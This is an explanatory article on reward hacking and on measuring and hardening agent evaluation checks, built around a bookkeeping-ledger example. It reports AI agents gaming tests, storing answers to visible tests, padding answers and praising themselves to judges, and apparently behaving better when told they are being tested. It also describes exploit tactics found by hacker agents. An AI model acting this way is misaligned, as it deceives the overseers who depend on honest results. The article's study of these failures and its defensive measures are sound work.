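A stronger judge removed most of the wrong credits, but the trained model still got worse in other ways. A panel of three models compared the original model's medical answers with those it gave after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

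The rubric-free marks, on seven-point scales, suggest why. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

In a classification of 12,956 rubric items, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% concerned whether statements were true or whether the answer avoided a fault. During training, the share of items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. A judge can apply such a rubric perfectly and still reward these answers, because the rubric lets it deduct very little for errors.

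The weighted rubric for transaction 118 has the same problem. It offers ten points for content and deducts at most two for faults. Suppose the agent could add a sentence that is equally likely to earn two points or to be false and lose one. Adding it would gain half a point on average. The deduction applies only once, so further false statements lose no more points. An agent trained on that rubric would learn to guess. The mandatory item against false statements removes that incentive, provided the judge catches them.

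The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because nobody retrained the model with a better-balanced rubric. The rubric-free judges may also favour shorter answers, although that wouldn't explain the extra false claims. The rising HealthBench scores don't settle the question, since 76.1% of the weight in that benchmark's rubrics also rewards the presence of content.

Using the strong judge reduced the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. But even in science, the rubric-free judges preferred the trained model's answers only 37.6% of the time.

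### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell when exploitation starts because nobody knows the true quality of each answer or all the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) gets around this by adding a known bias. The researchers scored each answer with an ordinary judge, then added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen irrelevant feature. They trained the model on the total and tracked the two parts separately.

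They tried four features on two kinds of task. Exploitation counted as having begun once the gap between the two scores was large enough and the feature was common enough among high-scoring answers. It began in six of the eight runs:

| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction-following tasks | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not seen | Step 68 |
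| Praise of its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A set format | Step 301 | Not seen |

How soon a feature became a shortcut seemed to depend on how often it already appeared in good answers. On each kind of task, features that were more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps became shortcuts sooner. This makes sense because training on good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. In the ledger, good explanations usually cite an invoice number, so an agent might quickly discover that a judge gives too much credit for invoice numbers. A tester might easily miss that bias because citing invoices looks like good work.

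Exploiting the bias also made the model less capable than it would have been with unbiased training. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. Training with the other two shortcuts raised it only to 43.2 and 44.4, so those models lost most of the possible gain.

The bonus was artificial and the model small, so these results are weak evidence of how often exploitation happens in practice, but they are more useful for comparing ways to detect it. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compared answers from early and late in training, without access to the separate scores. It found all six starting points, with a total error of 120 steps. Two monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six. A single answer that ends "this explanation is thorough and complete"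 looks harmless, but if almost every recent answer ends that way and the early ones didn't, the judge is probably rewarding that ending.

### Changing the rubric at every step

If a rubric never changes during training, a shortcut that works once will keep working at every later step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a given question are scored on the same remaining items, so their scores are comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

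The judge in training was again GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to questions from a separate benchmark. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, Sonnet's score for its medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept climbing, to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then, every science answer reached the length limit, so some of the drop may come from answers that were cut off.

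Removing about half the items at each step helped, but didn't stop the decline:

| Sonnet's score, 8-billion-parameter model | No dropout | About 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, peak | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Medicine, average over steps 400 to 600 | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, peak | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science, average over steps 400 to 600 | 50.4% | 57.4% |

The largest gain in any medical run was 3 points, with a smaller model. Removing 60% of the items gave a slightly worse result than removing none, perhaps because the remaining items no longer covered everything that mattered.

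Some rubrics state the same requirement twice, which weakens the method. If the process removes each item independently with 50% probability, both copies disappear only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar items and removing them together raises that to half the time, and it improved the results further at every model size.

Without dropout, the science model's best score was 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout, so stopping training at that peak would have helped more than dropout did. Finding the peak requires an independent measure of quality, because the training judge's score was still rising.

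### Tests that the agent can see

Code checks have the same weakness, even though they involve no misreading. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent could see and run tests of single features, but it never saw a second set of tests that combined those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

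The held-out tests add no requirements beyond the written specification, and a reference solution passes both the visible and held-out tests. The researchers subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out results varied much more. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and held-out scores on average, though even the strongest had some gap. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under three search methods.

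The gap also grew with the size of the task. For tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning the program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

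Selecting versions by test score can favour an exploit. In one run, the task was to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The agent first produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests.

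Such cases were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

Adding combined tests to the visible set doesn't reliably narrow the gap. It cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points, and the gaps on several other tasks hardly changed. The ledger's author should therefore hold back some combinations of errors, such as a duplicate invoice that also has a wrong date, even if the visible ledgers contain many others.

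### Wrong fixes in training data

Weak tests do lasting damage if developers use them to choose training examples. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers trained it on 5,016 records of agents fixing bugs, all kept because the fixes passed the tests. As in the ledger example, this was the simple kind of training in which a model imitates whatever passed.

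Rajan left out fixes identical to the known correct one. For 873 of the others, a model wrote a short program that ran the accepted fix and the correct fix on the same inputs. The two fixes behaved differently on at least one input in 60.7% of cases, but many of those inputs were unrelated to the reported bug. In 169 cases (19.4%), the difference appeared on an input that the bug report described.

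Even that doesn't prove a fix is wrong. A model reviewed the 169 and classified 60 (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes. It classified 91 as harmless, because they differed only in things like the order of results, and left 18 undecided. In 15 of the harmless cases, the accepted fix followed the bug report more closely than the "correct" one.

No person labelled the cases, but a second model reviewed them without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 but called another 32 wrong, so the rate could be from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on the reviewer.

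In a sample from R2E-Gym, another training set, the same procedure found that 5.4% of the accepted fixes were wrong. The figure was 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces, a newer set, but the review there was stricter, which may explain part of the drop.

It isn't clear how much this harms the trained model, and Rajan makes no claim about it. Zhao and colleagues cite two studies that give some grounds for concern. In one, cheating in 1% of the training examples led to severe exploitation once reinforcement learning began. In the other, reinforcement learning raised agents' exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. But most wrong fixes in these sets probably aren't cheating, so the 1% result may not apply to them.

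### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes the tests of ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so every pass is an exploit. One version changes a single expected value. If the instructions imply that f(2) is 4, for example, the test requires 5. The other version adds a copy of an existing test with a different expected answer, so no consistent program can pass both. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, and should ideally report the conflict.

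Developers now run similar tests and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these exploit rates:

| Impossible tasks | Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
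| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model did better throughout, but still exploited a fifth of the programming tasks after a prompt told it not to.

More recent models have much lower rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could be nearly 3% even after 100 trials without a failure.

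The larger difficulty is that a model may recognise the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task designed to tempt it. The rate dropped to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

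This was a quick experiment on a single task, and its author calls it very tentative, but Anthropic's own tests are consistent with it. The system card for the related model Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the card doesn't make clear in which direction those choices changed, or by how much. A low exploit rate in an obvious test may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves on a company's real ledger.

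### Honest mistakes or exploits

An agent can pass a weak test without exploiting it. It may have tried to do the task, got part of it wrong and passed because the tests missed the fault. Much of the coding evidence fits this explanation. In SpecBench, the weaker models had the larger gaps, which looks more like lack of skill than deliberate exploitation. Of the nine wrong fixes that Rajan found in Open-SWE-Traces, seven were partial fixes or broke something else. In the other two, the tests checked only unrelated work, so an agent could pass without working on the reported bug.

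Still, some of the documented cases are hard to explain as mistakes:

| Kind of failure | Documented case | Honest mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Zhao and colleagues: a "compiler" that looks up the visible tests | Almost certainly not |
| Special treatment of the test | Rajan: a fix that skips the one path the test examines | Very unlikely |
| Incomplete work | Zhao and colleagues: database features that fail when combined | Usually |
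| Padding | Mahmoud and colleagues: longer answers with more false claims | A trained habit, which needs no intent |
| Appeals to the judge | Wang and colleagues: answers that praise themselves | A trained habit, which needs no intent |
| False account of the work | peralice: stated numbers that differ from those in the code | Possible once, unlikely as a pattern |

A gap between visible and held-out test scores doesn't distinguish the stored-answer compiler from the incomplete database, because both produce one. Finding the test's file names, random seeds or expected outputs in the program is better evidence, because there is no legitimate reason for a program to contain them.

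Passes on impossible tasks are also good evidence of exploitation, because incompetence alone will almost never produce the one wrong answer that the altered test accepts. However, an agent might pass because it assumes that the test is right and the instructions are out of date. The pass rate fell from 37.5% to 20.0% after a prompt against hacking, which suggests that some passes came from this misunderstanding. Changing the answer to match the test is defensible if the agent discloses the change, but not if it hides it.

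Another sign is behaviour that depends on things unrelated to the task. Telling an agent that it is in a benchmark doesn't make an arithmetic problem easier, so it shouldn't cut the number of honest mistakes by four-fifths. But it might make the agent more careful or clarify what the tester wants, so this evidence is weaker than a table of stored answers.

The agent's intent matters for choosing a repair, but not for deciding whether to accept the work. A wrong ledger is still wrong, whatever the agent was trying to do. Incomplete work calls for a more capable agent or tests of the missing cases, while an agent that stores answers will also store the answers to new tests if it can see them.

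The ledger's author can often tell whether an agent is reading the records or repeating a stored answer by changing the right answer. Suppose the agent has seen earlier versions of the test, in which transaction 118 should be $450. The author changes the invoice and the bank statement to $460 and runs the agent again. An agent that reads the records will enter $460, or some other figure if it misreads them. If it still enters $450, it is almost certainly repeating a stored answer.

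## Measuring the criteria with outputs known to be good or bad

The author of the ledger criteria doesn't have to wait for an agent to expose the gaps in them. A tester can give the checks some outputs whose quality is already known and see which ones they accept. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run null agents, which do none of the work. The checks should reject what they produce.
2. Run several different reference solutions, which are outputs known to be correct. The checks should accept them all.
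3. Make mutants, which are copies of a correct output with one known fault each. The checks should reject them.
4. Calculate the false-accept rate (α) from the bad outputs and the false-reject rate (β) from the good ones.

Testing starts with null agents because they take minutes to write. If one passes, the criteria need to be fixed before anyone measures them more precisely.

### Null agents and other cheap tests

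One null agent isn't enough, because different ways of doing nothing get past different checks. For the ledger, a tester could use four:

- one that stops at once and leaves every file as it was
- one that submits an empty ledger and an empty file of explanations
- one that submits the original ledger with the same sentence as all 12 explanations
- one that copies every invoice and bank statement into the file of explanations

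The last one is for checks that only search the text for a required fact. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found such checks in τ-bench, the benchmark on which an idle agent scored 38%. In 2% of its airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, an agent passes if it prints the whole database. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a model judge accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A".

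Under the UIUC Kang Lab's checklist, which this paper introduced, developers should publish the scores of trivial agents alongside those of real ones. If a real agent scores no better than a null agent, the tester should first confirm that the real agent ran properly. Bhardwaj and colleagues nearly published a false result about one company's agent, which failed all four of their tasks while three other agents passed every task on the first attempt. Their setup hadn't given the agent permission to write files, and the agent worked in a folder that the check didn't read.

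Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to examine ten popular benchmarks. In seven of them, passing the check didn't reliably mean that the agent had done the task. Seven of the ten also had tasks that were broken or that an agent could pass without the skill they were meant to test. They then used the checklist to repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites.

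| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the tests, despite a password on the archive that held them | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The random test inputs varied in value, but never in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The check looked for a delay command in the database log, whether or not the command had run | 32.5 points too high |
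| OSWorld | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The researchers found another fault in CVE-Bench when they noticed that agents always passed one kind of attack. The agents could reach the target server directly, without attacking the website. A task that every agent passes is therefore worth rechecking, as is an easy task that every agent fails.

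### Several reference solutions

The fault in OSWorld made the checks reject correct work. A reference solution can reveal this kind of fault, though a null agent can't, and the checklist recommends including an automatic solver that completes every task. But people often write a check with one particular solution in mind, so if that solution passes, this is only weak evidence that the check accepts other correct solutions.

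For the ledger, the tester could prepare one solution that removes the first copy of invoice 311 and another that removes the second. Some solutions should list the transactions in a different order, write $450 as 450.00, or keep explanations to one short sentence. If the task allows an agent to cancel an entry by adding an opposite one, the tester also needs a solution that does this.

The best-known false rejects come from SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real fix to an open-source program and uses the tests that came with that fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

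- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

In one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests check what it does. Another task describes one problem, but its tests come from a fix for three problems.

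OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model found hard, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500.

An agent passing a test doesn't prove that the test is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered the required parameter from a later version of the software. So the people or agents who write reference solutions should not have seen the original solution.

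OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

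"Broken" tasks include those whose tests let incomplete fixes pass, so the share of broken tasks is not a false-reject rate. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Some broken tasks can also still be passed. The best models already passed 80.3% of all tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

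Even a low rate of mistaken tests can cause many false rejects, because one failed test is enough to block a program. In one of Sion and April's setups, only 0.7% of the verifier's tests wrongly failed the reference program, but the verifier still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. Tests that a model writes to close a known gap can be wrong much more often. Rajan found that 65 of 105 such tests (61.9%) failed on the known correct fix. Every new test should therefore run on the reference solutions before it can reject anything.

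### Eight mutants of the ledger

Suppose the bookkeeper first drafts three criteria: debits equal credits, every transaction has a category, and every correction the agent lists has an explanation. Each transaction records a debit and a matching credit, and the clerk's mistake in transaction 118 affected only the debit. The tester makes eight mutants from a correct ledger with correct explanations.

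| Mutant | Debits equal credits | Categories present | Explanations present |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows deleted | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Transaction 57 deleted | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Correction to 118 with the sign reversed, so the debit is $630 instead of $450 | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Two debits changed by $90 in opposite directions | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Second copy of invoice 311 put back | Misses | Misses | Misses |
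| One category left blank | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| A wage payment recorded as travel | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Explanation for 118 replaced with an invented discount | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The draft criteria accept six of the eight bad outputs. For example, deleting transaction 57 removes both its debit and its credit, so the totals still agree. Five of the six would fail the later requirements about surviving transactions, matching invoices and unchanged entries. The sixth, an invented discount, needs a model judge or a person to catch it.

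The third criterion catches none of these mutants, so they don't show whether it works. The tester should add a ninth mutant with a blank explanation.

### Two rates, each with its own denominator

The tester calculates α from the defective outputs only and β from the correct ones only. Each rate also needs an interval, because small sets leave a lot of uncertainty. A common choice is the Wilson interval:

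(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of outputs used to calculate it, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Six misses out of eight give an α of 75%, with an interval from 41% to 93%. For the earlier tester with 50 faulty and 50 correct ledgers, α was 20% (11% to 33%) and β was 4% (1% to 13%).

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If real agents mostly make mistakes that are missing from the set, the true α could lie far outside the interval. A rate measured on mutants is better for comparing two drafts of a check than for predicting how much bad work will pass.

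### Who should make the mutants

If the bookkeeper also invents the mutants, the mutants will probably have unequal totals and missing categories, because those are the faults the bookkeeper had in mind when writing the criteria. The criteria will catch them, and α will look excellent. But a fault the bookkeeper never thought of will be missing from both the criteria and the mutants.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore made two sets of mutants without using the checks. A program made the first set by mechanically editing correct outputs. A test reads that program's code and fails if the code loads a check, reads a check's source, treats a task differently because of its name, or starts another program. Five AI agents made the second set after seeing each task's instructions, its public description and a correct output, but not the check. The team stored a digital fingerprint of what each agent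 saw, so a test fails if anyone later shows the agents more.

These precautions keep the checks out of the generator's inputs, but the team still remembers the checks. The team wrote them, along with the tasks and the mechanical edits, and developed the edits while repairing the checks. Having outsiders write the faults helps. In the experiment by Sion and April, models from two other companies wrote two of the three test services, including 32 of the 46 faults. The independent verifier still did better than the builder's own tests on those two services, although the whole advantage came from one of them.

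The two kinds of mutant expose different faults. Mechanical edits take little effort and are repeatable, but Bhardwaj and colleagues' program changes only one file at a time, so it can't break a relation between two files. One of their tasks requires every source file to have a matching test, so the team had to leave it out of the mechanical set. The agents then found four defects in its check, more than in any other task's check. For example, it accepted a test that loaded nothing and checked nothing. In a task about passwords stored in code, an agent got past the check by splitting the password into two pieces. The 38 mutants written by agents exposed 16 defects in total.

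But mechanical mutants can also reveal faults that attackers overlook. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and altered them in simple ways, such as scaling the numbers, adding noise or shuffling rows. This produced 780 mutants, and 5 of the 40 graders accepted some that were clearly wrong. One grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when every location was "not a number". Models that had tried to cheat on these tasks had not exploited any of the five graders, perhaps because they were looking for shortcuts rather than for fields the graders did not check.

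A model asked for a bad output may produce a good one instead. Rajan asked a model for wrong patches that would pass a task's tests. When the prompt included none of the correct fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed were the correct fix, compared with 6 of 141 when the prompt included part of it. It therefore seems best to show whoever writes the bad outputs a correct output but hide the check.

### Why a missed mutant must stay in the count

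In ordinary mutation testing, some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them and testers remove them from the count. Automating this by removing every mutant that the check accepts would hide the check's errors. If the mutants really are defective, the accepted ones are the false accepts, so removing them makes α zero however bad the check is. For the bookkeeper's draft, this would remove the six mutants it missed and leave a perfect score on the other two.

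To avoid this, the tester should label each mutant "defective" or "correct" when making the edit, before any check runs. If a label later looks wrong, someone who hasn't seen the check's result should compare the mutant with the task's requirements. This review should cover both the mutants the check rejected and those it accepted.

### From zero false accepts to 23.3%

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied their method to their own catalogue of 69 tasks and found 47 defects in checks that had already passed review and shipped. They counted the stored tests that stop each defect from coming back. Of the 34 defects that let bad work through, 14 had survived a partial repair. One check can have several defects, so the total is not the number of tasks with a bad check. An earlier version of the paper reported 65 defects, a figure from the release notes that the team could not reproduce.

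After the repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 defective mutants, which gives an upper bound of 1.8% for α. They also accepted all 62 correct variants, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% for β. But the same mutants had guided the repairs, so the first result mainly shows that these mutants reveal no further gaps in the checks.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 209 mutants, because 171 of them came from making the same three edits to the outputs of 57 tasks: emptying the file, filling it with blank space and replacing it with filler text. These edits test nearly the same thing. If each task counts only once, the 3/n rule gives a bound of about 5% for the mechanical set, instead of the reported 2.2%.

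The team then left the checks unchanged and tried a new family of mutants, which kept an output's structure but removed its content. For instance, a document had headings with nothing under them, and a program had functions that did nothing. The checks accepted 14 of 60 defective mutants, or 23.3% (14% to 35%), and rejected none of 35 correct variants.

In ten of the 14 cases, the check passed because it examined a collection that was now empty. Three others occurred because the team had added a requirement for text under each heading to the runbook check, but not to similar checks for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing terms. The first set of mutants couldn't reveal this because emptying a file also deletes its headings.

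The raw count was 21 false accepts out of 67, or 31%. The team reviewed all 21 and removed seven that weren't defective. One task, for example, requires tests without fixed waiting times, and an emptied test has none. But the team didn't review the 46 mutants that the checks had rejected. If some of those were also correct, they were false rejects, and α among the truly defective mutants was somewhat above 23.3%.

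All these figures come from a team measuring its own checks, so they are weak evidence of how often other people's checks fail. The change from zero to 23.3% is more useful, because the checks were the same both times. A tester who gets a zero should try a different kind of mutant before trusting the result, since more mutants of the same kind will probably give zero again.

### Positive controls

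The measurement can itself pass vacuously. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran their checks with a program that could at first handle only one kind. It returned nothing for the other kinds, so 24 of the 69 tasks disappeared from the results without an error message. (They call this a quarter of the catalogue, but it is about a third.) A separate test was meant to catch unjustified exclusions, but it identified tasks in the same way and missed the same ones. One of the missing tasks was the ledger, so the team didn't discover that the ledger's check accepted an empty file until they had fixed the measurement.

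Even with those tasks restored, the denominator still excluded the 84 mutants wrongly marked "could not run", which left seven tasks with no results.

Sion and April had the opposite problem. Their software ran some tests without the necessary inputs, so those tests failed on every program, including the correct one. Missing inputs accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. In one run, the agent that built the program identified the cause and refused to change its correct code.

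Laboratories guard against such failures with positive controls, which are samples that must give a known result if the test is working. For the ledger criteria, the tester can stop the measurement unless:

- a correct ledger passes at the start
- an obviously bad ledger fails
- the numbers of tasks, mutants and verdicts match totals set in advance
- every error has an explanation, and none counts as a pass or a rejection

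### Removing parts of the check

Another way to test a check is to damage the check instead of the output. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) did this with a verifier for packages of evaluation results, which checks that the files are unchanged and recalculates the headline numbers from them. An outside engineer had shown that the verifier accepted false numbers if the evidence file contained only the word "null". Hill accepted the engineer's repair, then found four more forgeries by hand. In one, capitalising the severity labels of failed cases reduced a security score from 0.45 to 0, because the verifier gave unknown labels no weight.

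Hill then deleted the verifier's 112 refusals, the lines of code that record a reason to reject a package, one at a time. After each deletion, Hill reran the tests and ran the verifier on 16 packages with known tampering. Neither the tests nor the packages detected 75 of the deletions. The packages alone detected only 10, and could have detected at most 16, because each package can expose at most one deletion.

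Repairing the four forgeries hardly improved coverage. The repairs added seven refusals, and the tests and packages covered two of them, so the total covered went from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. Writing a separate test for each of the 75 uncovered refusals among the original 112 raised the total to 112 of 119.

Before that, Hill's tool had reported a score of 119 out of 119. The repairs had broken two existing tests, so the test suite failed no matter what Hill deleted, and the tool counted every deletion as noticed. The tool now runs only if the tests pass on the undamaged verifier. Hill also found that merging four refusals into one shared function would shrink the denominator and could raise the score while less was being tested, so the tool now checks for a fixed number of refusals.

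This is one person's study of one program, and the exact share of untested refusals probably doesn't apply elsewhere. But the method is easy to use on the ledger. The tester removes one criterion at a time and reruns the eight mutants. Removing the balance criterion lets the reversed correction pass, and removing the category criterion lets the blank category pass. Removing the explanation criterion changes nothing, which confirms that the set needs the ninth mutant.

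Deleting criteria can't reveal a missing criterion. Hill's method pointed to three of the four forgeries but missed the fourth, which worked because the verifier had no rule requiring a check for every evidence file. Likewise, deleting criteria from the bookkeeper's draft wouldn't show that it lacks a rule about surviving transactions, but the mutant without transaction 57 does.

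## Searching for exploits and repairing the criteria

Planted faults test only for problems that someone has already imagined. An attacker, meaning an agent told to pass the check without doing the work, can find others. The attacker needs to search again after every repair, because the repaired check may have new weaknesses.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why testing a repair against a fixed set of exploits isn't enough. Their system, BenchJack, looks for ways to score highly on a benchmark without solving its tasks. It found an exploit for each of ten benchmarks, and a second agent then patched the benchmarks. The patches blocked almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

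One task can also have several separate weaknesses. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must set up a virtual display. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, running a dummy process with the expected name, or replacing the program that reports the display settings, so blocking one of these exploits leaves the other two.

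### The hacker, the fixer and the solver

Zhong and colleagues automate the search with three agents. The hacker tries to pass without doing the task, the fixer repairs the check, and the solver does the task honestly. For each task, the loop works like this:

1. The solver tries the original task up to four times. If it never passes, the loop leaves the task out.
2. The hacker gets up to three attempts, and each new attempt starts with a summary of the failed ones. If all three fail, the loop ends.
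3. The fixer reads the successful attack and the check's code, then changes the check to block the exploit. If it decides that the hacker really did the task, it changes nothing.
4. The solver tries the task under the changed check.
5. If the solver passes, the loop keeps the change and the hacker attacks the new version. If the solver fails, the loop discards the change, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

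The loop runs for at most ten rounds. Tasks that use the same checking software can share repairs, so each fixer doesn't have to reinvent them.

To find out how common exploitable tasks are, the researchers had three models attack 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks without seeing the checks. A model judge confirmed exploits in 323 tasks, or 16%, and people who reviewed the first 49 of these found no mistakes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same total of 3,632 successful attacks but counts 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. Its count for Terminal Bench 2.0 is 47 of 89 tasks, up from 13, so the 16% is only a rough estimate.

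### How much the loop helped

Zhong and colleagues tried the loop on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. Both the hacker and the fixer used Gemini 3 Flash. The attackers in the final test were stronger models that couldn't read the check. In some attacks, they received a description of an exploit that people or other models had already published.

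| Test | Attacker | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, no hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

A weaker model can therefore build defences that work against a stronger one. This is useful because nobody can test criteria on agents that don't exist yet.

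The difference between the benchmarks probably comes from how much their tasks have in common. All the KernelBench tasks in the test use the same check, so a repair for one protects the rest. The final check for one task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal Bench tasks vary much more, and some have faults that no change to the check can fix. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but a check run afterwards can't distinguish this from an ordinary deletion.

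The zeros for KernelBench also call for some caution, because the researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same programs against every version of the check. They argue that this is fair because the attackers saw neither the check nor its verdicts. But an agent that learns from a rejection might get past a check that stops this fixed set of bad outputs.

### Why the loop needs a solver

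In the KernelBench experiment, the researchers saved effort by testing each repair on the reference solution instead of having a solver agent do the task again. The fixer then blocked a standard way of loading graphics code that the task instructions themselves demonstrated. The reference solution didn't use that method, so nothing in the loop revealed the mistake.

By the final round, the check rejected every attack, but also every honest solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Its false-accept rate (α) was zero and its false-reject rate (β) was 100%. The zeros in the table come from a later version, which the fixer relaxed after the researchers showed it an honest solution that the check had rejected. This version accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked the attacks.

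A repair can exclude good work even when the loop includes a solver. The Terminal Bench loop had a solver agent, yet the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the fixer added a check that compared part of the agent's calculation with the reference. The check blocked faked results but also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different formula.

Zeng and colleagues added two more safeguards. A reviewing model rejects changes that weaken the check or alter the task, and the loop reruns saved good solutions on every repaired version. Claude Opus 5's honest pass rate was 91.2% with the solver and both safeguards in place, and 71.2% with none of the three. Removing only the solver made no visible difference (91.5%), while removing only the saved solutions lowered the rate to 87.6%. The saved solutions may therefore help maintain the honest pass rate more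 than the solver does, on average.

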